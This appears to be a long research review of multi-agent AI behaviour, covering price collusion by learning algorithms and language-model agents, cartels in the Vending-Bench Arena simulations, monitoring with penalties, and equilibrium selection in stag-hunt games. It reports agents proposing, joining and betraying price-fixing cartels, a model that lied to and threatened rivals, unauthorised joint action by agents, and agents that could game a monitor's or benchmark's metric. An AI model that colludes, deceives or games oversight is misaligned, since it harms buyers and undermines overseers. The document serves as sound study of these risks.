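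In a single round the high price would not last, because a firm that undercuts to $1.66 earns $41.2 instead of $33.7. Repetition can sustain it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each firm charges $1.92 until the other undercuts it, and $1.47 from then on. An undercutter gains $7.5 once and loses $11.4 in every later round, so undercutting does not pay if the chance of another round is above about 40 per cent. The threat is believable because $1.47 is itself an equilibrium, so a firm that expects the other to charge $1.47 does best to charge the same.

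The firms don't need to communicate, as long as each expects the other to retaliate. This makes the pattern difficult to handle under competition law, which distinguishes an agreement between firms from behavior that is merely similar. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein's warning that a cartel formed by self-taught algorithms may be very hard to prosecute, since the businesses that deploy them may not know what strategy the algorithms have learned.

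### From learning algorithms to language models

Until fairly recently, no one knew whether software would learn such a strategy without being told to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had programs set prices in essentially this market using Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. After enough practice, the programs charged more than the competitive price. They also answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds.

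The practical danger seemed limited, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. There is also some doubt about what the programs had learned. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites Abada and Lambin (2023) as suggesting that some apparent collusion comes from imperfect exploration. A program that stops experimenting before it discovers that undercutting is profitable will keep its price high without threatening to retaliate against competitors that undercut it.

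Language models remove the practical obstacles because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each copy was given both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer, and the two could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

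The instructions came in two versions, each used in 21 runs. One repeated that profit came first, and the other added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. With the reminder about undercutting, they averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and each firm earned $28.6. With the emphasis on profit, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. Two shopkeepers could therefore end up charging customers quite different prices because of a difference in wording that neither considered important.

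When Fish and colleagues told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price was still $1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. In the worked example, by contrast, a firm that gives little weight to later rounds should undercut because it has less to fear from a price war.

The same thing can happen when the agents are buying. When two bidders value an item equally and the higher bidder pays its own bid, competition should drive bids up to the full value and leave no profit. In such auctions, agents told that lower bids cost less kept an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value as profit, at the seller's expense, while agents told that higher bids win more often kept 0.6 per cent.

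### Is it really the fear of a price war?

Fish and colleagues think that fear of retaliation is part of the explanation. Of the 239 sentences in the agents' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. This raised prices by about 4 cents, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The researchers had to erase the agent's other notes, which complicates the comparison, but that alone would not explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

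The agents retaliated only mildly. Under the instructions that emphasized profit, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next round. At that rate, a firm that dropped from $1.92 to $1.66 would face a rival still charging about $1.89, far from the price war that would make undercutting a mistake. The average covers all price changes, and a large cut might provoke a stronger response. But when Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the one reminded about undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more.

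So some of the high prices may come from agents that overlook a profitable move, and more capable agents might compete harder. In the replication with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, prices averaged $1.79 and profits averaged $27.2 per firm, about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly profit. GPT-5.2 colluded less profitably than GPT-4 did with the same instructions, but buyers still paid far more than the competitive price. The lower profits fit the idea that more capable agents compete harder, but two models are too few to confirm it or show a trend.

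Evidence from real markets is thinner. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion would produce this result, but so would software that is better at working out what each customer will pay.

### Open price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena

Language models that can talk to each other sometimes form explicit cartels. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which several models each manage a vending machine at the same location. The company instructs each model to do whatever it takes to end the simulated year with as much money as possible.

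In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and was the only one to initiate price collusion. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Opus 4.8 was more restrained. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it turned down a proposal to raise prices together as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thought such refusals came more from fear of consequences than from ethics, whereas some earlier models had talked about what was right.

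The agreements can be fragile. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a round from July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol promptly cut its own price to $2.14. TechFeed, also drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

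Sol's move makes sense given the market. If three machines sell the same drinks side by side and every customer picks the cheapest, an undercutter gives up a cent per bottle and sells three times as many. Even if the cartel would collapse completely after one betrayal, each member would need to think another round at least 66 per cent likely before staying loyal was more profitable. The threshold was 40 per cent in the earlier example, where there were only two firms and their products differed.

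These results show that current models will propose, join and betray cartels when their instructions put profit above everything else. They are weaker evidence of how often an agent would do so for a real business, because there were few runs and some of the models may have treated the exercise as a game. However, an agent might behave the same way in a real market if it mistook that market for a simulation.

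### A written ban and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared two ways of stopping collusion in a market where two firms each decide how much of two products to make. Each firm can make a different one of the products more cheaply than its rival can. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making only the product it makes more cheaply.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two firms could each make two products. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total output, and a unit cost 40 for the firm that was better at making it and 50 for the other. If the firms compete, both make both products, and each product sells for about 63. If each firm makes only the product it is better at, as a monopolist, prices rise to 70 and each firm's profit per round rises from about 1,444 to 1,800.

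The new experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against copies of themselves and against each other. In one condition, the firms had no rules. In another, their instructions banned collusion. In the last, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and in extreme cases a suspension. Each condition had 90 runs, scored from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

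| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall. Grok-4 Fast's average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the score for every model and every pair. Models from different developers divided markets about as readily as copies of the same model, so using models from different developers would not have protected buyers here.

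However, the program based its penalties on the same measures as the score, namely how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. Firms that learned to avoid those patterns would score well even if they still colluded, which is a Goodhart effect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Lower profits do not show that the firms stopped colluding either, because the fines were deducted from profits.

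The score is also a doubtful guide to harm. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If two firms did this with opposite products, they would make 85 units of each and the price would be 57.5, lower than under competition, but they would still score 4 for severe collusion. The experiment is good evidence that penalties change what agents do and that a sentence in the instructions often doesn't, but finding out whether buyers gain would require looking at the prices they pay.

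### Does skill at cooperating become skill at colluding?

Much of what would help agents avoid conflict would also help them form a cartel. Sellers who meet only once cannot threaten each other with a price war, but the conditional commitments described earlier could still let them hold the price at $1.92. Better communication would help them agree on a price, and inspecting each other's code would have exposed Sol's plan to undercut. Clifton and his co-authors concede that work on cooperation between AGIs could make them better at colluding against people, but leave analyzing this risk to others.

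The worry goes beyond prices. In 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported incidents in which many AI agents acted together without authorisation, in one case during an attack on another company. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), Will Anderson relays OpenAI's view that training agents to work under other agents helped make them defer to the group.

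Training agents to be less trusting has its own risks. Anderson reports that when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic blamed this training and other training specific to business. Anderson says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs says only that Opus 4.8 had "largely shed" its predecessors' power-seeking and deceptive negotiating. These cartels came from teaching a model to compete, so a developer cannot prevent collusion just by not teaching cooperation.

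The usual reply is that skill at cooperating is different from concern for third parties. As Clifton and his co-authors describe the field, research on cooperative AI takes agents' preferences as given and tries to help them cooperate better. Making them kinder to outsiders would need separate work. In the worked example, modest concern for buyers would be enough. Each firm gains $11.4 per round from the high price and the buyers lose $38.8, so an agent that gave buyers' losses more than about 30 per cent of the weight it gave its own profit would prefer both firms to charge $1.47.

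The distinction is sound, but it leaves open who would have a reason to give agents this concern. A shop that profits from high prices has little reason to deploy an agent designed to avoid them. Clifton and his co-authors suggest that cooperative AI could help by letting principals make believable promises to build agents that care about others. Such promises make sense when both sides would gain from keeping them, as when two states each want the other's agents to be less aggressive. Two sellers have no such reason to promise each other lower prices, and customers are rarely organised enough to bargain for them. In markets, the developers who train the models or regulators would probably have to make agents care about others.

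Penalties do not depend on the agents' motives, and the results of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give some reason to think penalties can work. But they need an outsider who can see what the agents are doing. This suggests that the form of cooperation matters, because a regulator can read a public commitment and forbid it if it fixes prices, but can do little about a private understanding between agents. Anderson warns that if training rewards collusion and a monitor punishes it, agents may learn to collude more subtly.

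Manheim offers a different reassurance, that the failures he describes can also spoil collusion. Cartels have to agree on a price, notice cheating and respond without overreacting, and they can miscoordinate like any other group, as Sol's rivals found. But a failed cartel does not always help its customers. Some of the GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment charged more than $1.92, the price that would have earned them the most, which left buyers worse off than a perfectly competent cartel would have. Any protection that poor coordination does provide will shrink if the optimists are right about how well capable agents will learn to coordinate.

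## Which equilibrium do learning agents settle on?

People who hope that agents will cooperate and people who fear that they will collude both assume that agents can find the outcome that is best for them as a group. Agents that can talk and make binding commitments may find it by negotiating. Many agents will instead learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. In a stag hunt, this learning can lead to the good equilibrium or the safe one, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

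### Why learners drift towards the safe action

An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. It tracks each action's average reward and gradually chooses the actions with higher averages more often. It also has to explore, which means trying actions at random, to discover their rewards.

Suppose two independent learners begin the stag hunt from the opening section by choosing at random. Against a random partner, hunting stag has an average payoff of 2 and hunting hare 2.5, so both learners start to hunt hare more often. This lowers the average payoff from stag even further, and they end up hunting only hare. Neither has miscalculated, since stag did badly because the partner had not yet learned to hunt it.

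This is called relative overgeneralisation. The learner judges an action by how well it does against everything the partner might do, but should judge it by how well it does once the partner has adapted. Wiegand introduced the name in 2003 in work on evolutionary algorithms. The standard example is the "climbing game" from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). The two agents in this game always receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest.

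| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Play B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, the row player averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. C is also the column player's best action, so both start with C and get 5. The row player can then raise the payoff to 6 by switching to B, and the column player can raise it to 7 by doing the same. They typically get stuck there, because they would both have to switch to A at the same time to get 11, and if only one switches, both get −30.

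Whether exploration pushes learners towards the safe action depends on how often they explore and how far they have settled on stag. Suppose that each learner's policy in the stag hunt is to hunt stag 70 per cent of the time, just above the threshold of 2/3. If it also acts at random in a fifth of all rounds, its partner sees stag only 66 per cent of the time and does better with hare. If it acts at random in a tenth of rounds, its partner sees stag 68 per cent of the time and should stay with stag. A learner that has fully settled on stag could explore in well over half of all rounds before its partner would do better with hare. Exploration is therefore most likely to push agents towards hare early in training, when neither has settled.

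Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, derive a similar result for stag hunts in which hunting hare always gives the same payoff. A learner just above the threshold drifts down towards it as its partner explores, and keeps hunting hare once it falls below. They call the collapse irreversible, though a learner would presumably recover if something else brought its partner back to stag.

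Developers can make learners more tolerant of failed attempts to cooperate. Hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, gives worse-than-expected results less weight than better-than-expected ones, so a few failed stag hunts do not make the learner give up on cooperating. According to Ganguly and colleagues, such methods are good at discovering cooperation but fail to sustain it if the partner stays unpredictable.

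In the stag hunt in *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three learning algorithms reached the stag equilibrium in all 30 runs, while the others were inconsistent. However, that game gave two stag hunters 5 each instead of 4, which lowers the threshold to 1/2. Stag and hare then both average 2.5 against a random partner, so the learners have no initial incentive to favour hare. One of the three successful algorithms failed in a version of the concert game, and the paper suggests that the stag hunt payoffs may have suited that algorithm.

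### How rare mistakes select an equilibrium

Once a whole population has settled on stag or hare, an agent that switches alone does worse, so only a cluster of mistakes can move the population to the other equilibrium. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) examine which equilibrium such a population plays in the long run. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare.

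In the stag hunt, hare is stochastically stable because mistakes are far more likely to move the population from stag to hare than back. When everyone hunts stag, hare becomes the better choice once just over 1/3 of the population hunts hare by mistake. The reverse move requires more than 2/3 to hunt stag by mistake. In two-by-two games like this one, the method selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when the other equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that agents following existing trial-and-error rules with small random disturbances may end up at the safe equilibrium for the same reason.

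But a population can take a very long time to reach its long-run equilibrium. Suppose that in every round each agent makes the best reply to the previous round, except that it picks the wrong action 5 per cent of the time. In a population of ten stag hunters, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch everyone to hare, and this happens about once in 970 rounds. Switching back takes seven mistakes, which happens about once in 12 million rounds, so the ten agents would spend nearly all their time hunting hare. In a population of a hundred, switching from stag to hare takes 34 simultaneous mistakes, which would happen about once in 8 billion billion rounds, so a population that size effectively stays at whichever equilibrium it started in.

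This calculation seems to favour the optimistic view for large populations, as long as somebody can get them started on stag, but it assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that change can be much faster when agents deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the hundred agents stand in a circle and each hunts with the agents on either side. An agent with one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, so it hunts hare. If everyone is hunting stag and two adjacent agents switch to hare by mistake, hare hunting will therefore spread around the whole circle. Whether a good convention lasts among AI agents may depend on who deals with whom as much as on how well each agent reasons.

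### What people do in groups

The best-known experiments on this problem, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), had 107 people play in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, everyone privately chose a number from 1 to 7, which we can think of as effort. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

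Every number from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. In the first round, 31 per cent of players chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. By the tenth round, 72 per cent chose 1. When the experimenters removed the cost of choosing high numbers, most players went up to 7, but once the cost returned, they fell back towards 1 despite their recent success.

Smaller groups did much better. When two people played together repeatedly, nearly all pairs settled on 7. Raising one's number by 1 costs 10 cents and gains 20 cents if everyone else's number is at least that high, so it pays only if the chance of this is above 50 per cent. A player with one partner therefore needs to be just over 50 per cent confident in that partner, while a player with 15 others who choose independently needs to be more than 95 per cent confident in each of them.

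The groups in those experiments could not talk. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let players make non-binding announcements of their intentions before a two-person game like the stag hunt. Without announcements, nearly all pairs reached the safe outcome. Just over half reached the good outcome when one player could make an announcement, and about nine in ten did when both could. In *The Effects of Costless Pre-play Communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) found that messages also raised effort substantially in groups of nine.

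These results are encouraging for AI agents because they can exchange messages easily. However, the safe action in Cooper and colleagues' game gave the same payoff whatever the partner did, so a player who intended to play safe gained nothing by promising otherwise. In the stag hunt above, a hare hunter does gain by falsely promising to hunt stag, so agents may learn to ignore each other's messages.

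### Risk-seeking and risk-averse learners

A learner that dislikes uncertain payoffs has an extra reason to avoid stag. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) shows how attitudes to risk affect which equilibrium is stochastically stable. In its model, an agent values an uncertain payoff *R* at (1/*β*) log E[e^(*βR*)], where E is the average over what the partner might do. The agent is risk-seeking when *β* is positive, because good results get more weight, and risk-averse when *β* is negative. As *β* approaches zero, the value approaches the average payoff.

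The table applies their formulas to the stag hunt above. The threshold is the share of the population that must hunt stag before an agent prefers to join in.

| *β* | Value of stag against a random partner | Value of hare against a random partner | Threshold | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (risk-averse) | 1.13 | 2.44 | 0.88 | Hare |
| 0 (neutral) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.67 | Hare |
| 0.5 (risk-seeking) | 2.87 | 2.56 | 0.37 | Stag |

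Mohammadi and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a single cut-off for *β*. In large enough populations, agents with a *β* above it select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and agents with a *β* below it select the equilibrium whose action has the better worst case. For this stag hunt, the cut-off is about 0.28 if all mistakes are equally likely, and about 0.42 if mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. Attitude to risk makes no difference if the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also the safer one, for example if a lone stag hunter gets 1 and a lone hare hunter gets nothing. The result also extends to games with more actions, provided one equilibrium is clearly best by the relevant standard.

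The theorem gives developers a way to choose between the equilibria, but the attitude to risk they give an agent also affects its decisions when no partner is involved. An agent with a *β* of 0.5 would rather take an even chance of 4 or nothing than a certain 2.5. Few principals would want that attitude in an agent that manages their money. The theorem also assumes that everyone in the population has the same attitude. A single risk-seeking agent among cautious ones will often hunt stag alone and get nothing.

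Caution is a more natural choice for developers, but it can backfire. Ganguly and colleagues show that penalising variable payoffs raises the threshold for cooperation. For example, if an agent in the stag hunt subtracts half the standard deviation from each action's average payoff, its threshold rises from 0.67 to about 0.85. They propose instead that an agent should learn less from each stag hunt when its partner is unpredictable. They label the same setting of this method "risk-seeking" in one test, where it keeps cooperation going, and "risk-averse" in another, where it does not, which makes their experiments hard to interpret.

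Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) provide clearer experimental evidence in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They trained pairs of agents to collect resources on a nine-by-nine grid and then use them in a stag hunt. The less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 together, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20. Agents that maximised their average payoff also learned to hunt stag.

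The researchers then disrupted the partner by making it repeat a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, in some steps. As the disruption increased, the stag hunters lost a large share of their earnings, while the hare hunters kept nearly all of theirs. Gonzales and colleagues present this as a trade-off between performance and robustness, but each pair's losses are relative to its own starting point. A stag pair that lost half its earnings would still have about 30, more than a hare pair that lost nothing. On these numbers, hare hunters would earn more only if the disruption removed over two-thirds of the stag hunters' earnings.

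One study suggests that developers also cannot predict the equilibrium just from how cautious an agent seems. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) compared learners that maximise average reward with simulated people who follow prospect theory, a model from psychology in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. In its stag hunt, two reward-maximising learners settled on hare, but most pairings that included a simulated person reached stag. Dislike of losses might seem to favour hare, the safer choice, but prospect theory also changes how agents perceive probabilities and what they count as a loss, so the result does not contradict the theorem.

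### Conventions that only training partners share

Agents that coordinate well in self-play can still fail with new partners, because agents that train together may develop arbitrary conventions that other agents don't know. Stastny and colleagues' agents failed this way in a game about choosing a concert to attend together, when agents from separate training runs had settled on different concerts.

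*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, each scores 1, or 0.9 if it is the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine better levers and always score 1. Agents from different training runs have a one in nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so they average about 0.11 when paired. They would score 0.9 if they both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that agents can single out without having trained together.

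Their remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game during training, so that an agent cannot rely on its partner's private labels. In the lever game, the agent learns to pull the tenth lever. They also tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Agents trained by self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their usual partners, but only about 2.5 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to about 15, and to about 22 when combined with an extra training task. The method requires developers to know which parts of a game are interchangeable, which is easy for the colours of cards but much harder for something like the terms of a contract.

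Strangers can also fail to coordinate because they estimate payoffs slightly differently. Gonzales and colleagues give the example of a game in which two agents get 1 each if both choose the first action, *α* each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. If the true value of *α* is close to 1, one agent might estimate it at 0.99 and aim for the first equilibrium, while the other estimates it at 1.01 and aims for the second. Both would then get nothing.

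To avoid such jumps, the researchers trained agents to choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one, and to be somewhat risk-averse. With enough randomness and risk aversion, the game has a single equilibrium that changes only slightly when the estimates do. In the game Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their performance when the partner took a fixed action 30 per cent of the time. Agents trained to play Nash equilibria and agents without risk aversion kept less than 40 per cent.

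Moderately risk-averse agents also earned about two to three times as much as unfamiliar partners trained to play Nash equilibria. This is among the more promising recent results on unfamiliar partners, but it only compares the two agents within a pair. Both cooks share the reward for delivering soup, so the difference probably comes from the smaller rewards for steps such as filling a pot. It may mean that the risk-averse agent did more of the work, and it doesn't show how much more soup the pair delivered. A single, predictable equilibrium can also be a poor one. In the stag hunt, the same method with strong risk aversion led both agents to hunt hare.

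### Giving agents a stake in each other's payoffs

Developers could also change what agents are rewarded for. In *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) rewarded agents for their partners' payoffs as well as their own. They found that making even one agent in a group prosocial in this way can make the good outcome more likely and can benefit that agent too. The result also held in more complex games, including some where agents learned from images.

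In the stag hunt, a fairly small stake in the partner's success is enough to remove the initial drift towards hare. If an agent adds *w* times its partner's payoff to its own, its threshold for hunting stag becomes (2 − *w*)/(3 + 3*w*). The threshold is 2/3 for a selfish agent, 1/2 when *w* is 0.2, and 1/6 when the agent values both payoffs equally.

One prosocial agent can also lead a selfish one to hunt stag. If both start by choosing at random, an agent that cares equally about both payoffs values stag at 5.5 and hare at 3.5, while its selfish partner values stag at 2 and hare at 2.5. The prosocial agent therefore has a much stronger incentive to move towards stag than its partner has to move towards hare. If both learn at a rate that reflects these incentives, the prosocial agent will soon hunt stag more than 2/3 of the time, and the selfish agent will then do better by hunting stag too.

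Prosocial agents are less useful to their principals in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, an agent that valued both payoffs equally would always cooperate. A selfish partner would defect and get 5, leaving the prosocial agent's principal with nothing. It also matters whose payoffs an agent values. Two pricing agents that valued each other's profits would have less reason to undercut each other, so their customers would pay more.

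### What would settle the dispute?

Existing experiments provide less evidence about equilibrium selection than their results suggest, because many use games in which neither equilibrium has an advantage at the start. Small differences in the learning method or starting point can then decide the outcome. The stag hunts in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Gonzales and colleagues, and Waldner and colleagues all have a threshold of exactly 1/2. Gonzales and colleagues describe hare as risk-dominant, but neither equilibrium is risk-dominant with their payoffs.

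A better test would keep the agents the same and vary the payoff for hunting hare, so that the threshold moved from well below 1/2 to well above it. If agents switched to hare soon after the threshold passed 1/2, risk dominance would be a good predictor of what they learn. If they still reached stag at a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, without special rewards or a risk-seeking attitude, that would strongly support the optimistic view. Because keeping a good convention is much easier than escaping a bad one, researchers would also need to start some groups at hare.

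The test should then vary the agents' capability, since the optimistic view is about capable agents but most of these experiments used simple learners. More capable agents might reason about the payoffs instead of averaging over random play, as people seem to do when they begin with high numbers in the effort game. Experiments with language models can test this directly. Researchers should also pair agents from different developers, try larger groups, and compare results with and without messages. They should report what each agent earned, since an agent that loses nothing when its partner misbehaves may have had little to lose.

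## What language-model agents do in coordination and shared-resource games

The agents in the previous section learned by trial and error. A language model can read the rules, reason about its partner and choose a good action in the first round, so it is a better test of the claim that capable agents reach good outcomes together. The results so far depend heavily on the kind of game.

Agents that fail to reach the good equilibrium of a stag hunt lack confidence in each other or predict each other badly, and more capable agents might do better on both counts. But in a social dilemma, an agent that defects may understand the game perfectly. Greater capability could then make the joint outcome worse, unless the agents care about each other or find a way to change the incentives.

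### Matching a partner's choice

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials of mostly ten rounds each. The models behaved similarly in auctions and other competitive games. Their coordination scores were also similar, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85, and models that cost half a cent per trial did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which cost 15 cents. Capability therefore appears to make little difference to coordination.

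The score is a poor guide to joint outcomes, however, because it only measures how often two players choose the same option. In the stag hunt, which had the same payoffs as in the opening section, two agents that always hunt hare get the maximum score, although each would earn twice as much if both hunted stag. The average also includes matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wants the choices to match and the other does not.

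The nine most capable models also never played against another model. In the coordination games, their opponents were fixed programs that always chose one option, always chose the other, or alternated. This tests whether a model can spot a simple pattern, but it doesn't show which equilibrium two capable models would reach together.

The bargaining games are more informative, at least for the 16 mostly cheaper models that did play each other. Their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the total, so typical demands were compatible. This is mild evidence against the clashes of greedy demands that Clifton worries about. Modest demands can be wasteful too. In one of these games any unclaimed share is lost, so two agents that each ask for 32 per cent lose more than a third of the total.

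### A stag hunt in which agents pay to help each other

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested models from mid-2026 in a game that has the structure of a stag hunt but doesn't look like one. Two agents each pick from several options with published values, and one of each agent's options is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which. To check, it must give up 0.10 and a small task of its own worth 0.35, and it can then post a warning. An agent that picks its best safe option earns 0.15, and if both agents do, each earns another 0.50.

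In the main version, the unsafe option always has the highest published value, so an agent without a warning will probably choose it. If it does, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner investigates | Partner does its own task |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigate** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Do own task** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to investigate, and also for both to do their own tasks. If the partner investigates with probability *p*, investigating pays 0.65*p* − 0.10 on average and the agent's own task pays 0.35 + 0.15*p*. Investigating is better only when *p* is above 0.9, so an agent needs much more trust in its partner here than in the opening section's stag hunt, where the threshold was 2/3.

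Malenfant ran 45 episodes with each model in the table. An agent that chose valid actions at random succeeded in about 12 per cent of episodes.

| | Agents investigated | Team succeeded | Output in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44.4% | 20.0% | 68.9% |
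| Claude Fable 5 | 26.7% | 0% | 48.9% |

Sol's perfect record is impressive, since simple learners would very likely have drifted to the safe equilibrium. But trust may explain less of it than it seems to, because Malenfant scored each episode by the average of the two agents' results. If an agent adopts that average as its goal, it also counts how much its warning benefits its partner, and the confidence it needs falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

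Sol's response to higher costs fits this explanation. Once investigating costs more than 0.15, a selfish agent should stop even if it is certain its partner will investigate, because the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The team still gains from investigating until the cost reaches 0.30. Sol investigated 98.9 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70 per cent at 0.30 and 4.4 per cent at 0.40, so it mostly stopped investigating around the point where the team stopped gaining. Opus 4.8's rate fell in a similar way, but less sharply.

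In a separate test of 3,015 decisions per model, Malenfant gave each model a scripted partner that always did its part, and varied how much of the team's reward the model itself would receive. Sol investigated almost exactly when doing so would raise its own payoff, so it seems to pursue whichever score the game gives it. Fable 5, by contrast, investigated in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where this would lower its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

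Fable 5 was very willing to help a reliable partner, yet its teams never succeeded in the open game. It may not have expected its partner to help in return, or the failure may have little to do with cooperation, since about half of its output broke the format rules. Size did not predict success among the smaller open models either. Qwen3-4B succeeded in 21.3 per cent of episodes and the much larger Qwen3.6-27B in 0.9 per cent, again with many invalid answers.

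Team success can also be a misleading measure of cooperation. When Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite Muse Spark's instructions for a higher score, team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but the share of agents that investigated fell from 51 per cent to almost none. The new instructions simply told agents to avoid the option with the highest published value. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one. This is a Goodhart effect, and anyone watching only the score would have concluded that the agents had learned to cooperate.

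### A stag hunt with false reports

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had seven models play stag hunts in groups of two to five copies. Stag hunters get 4 each if enough agents join and nothing otherwise, while hare hunters always get 2. Without interference, five of the seven models earned the maximum of 4 in every game. GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 3.6.

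These excellent results came from a game that made cooperation easy. Agents moved in turn and saw the earlier moves. Most games without interference had only two agents, so the second agent knew what the first had done and faced no risk. The instructions also told agents to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. An agent that hunts stag under those instructions may just be doing what its developer asked, so the results are weak evidence of which equilibrium a self-interested agent would choose.

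In the main experiment, the simulator secretly reversed the choices of some agents. If one of these agents chose stag, the game counted the choice as hare, and the other agents saw a hare hunter with a plausible excuse. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the hunt succeeded in 97 per cent of rounds when one agent's choices were reversed and in 12 per cent when four agents' choices were.

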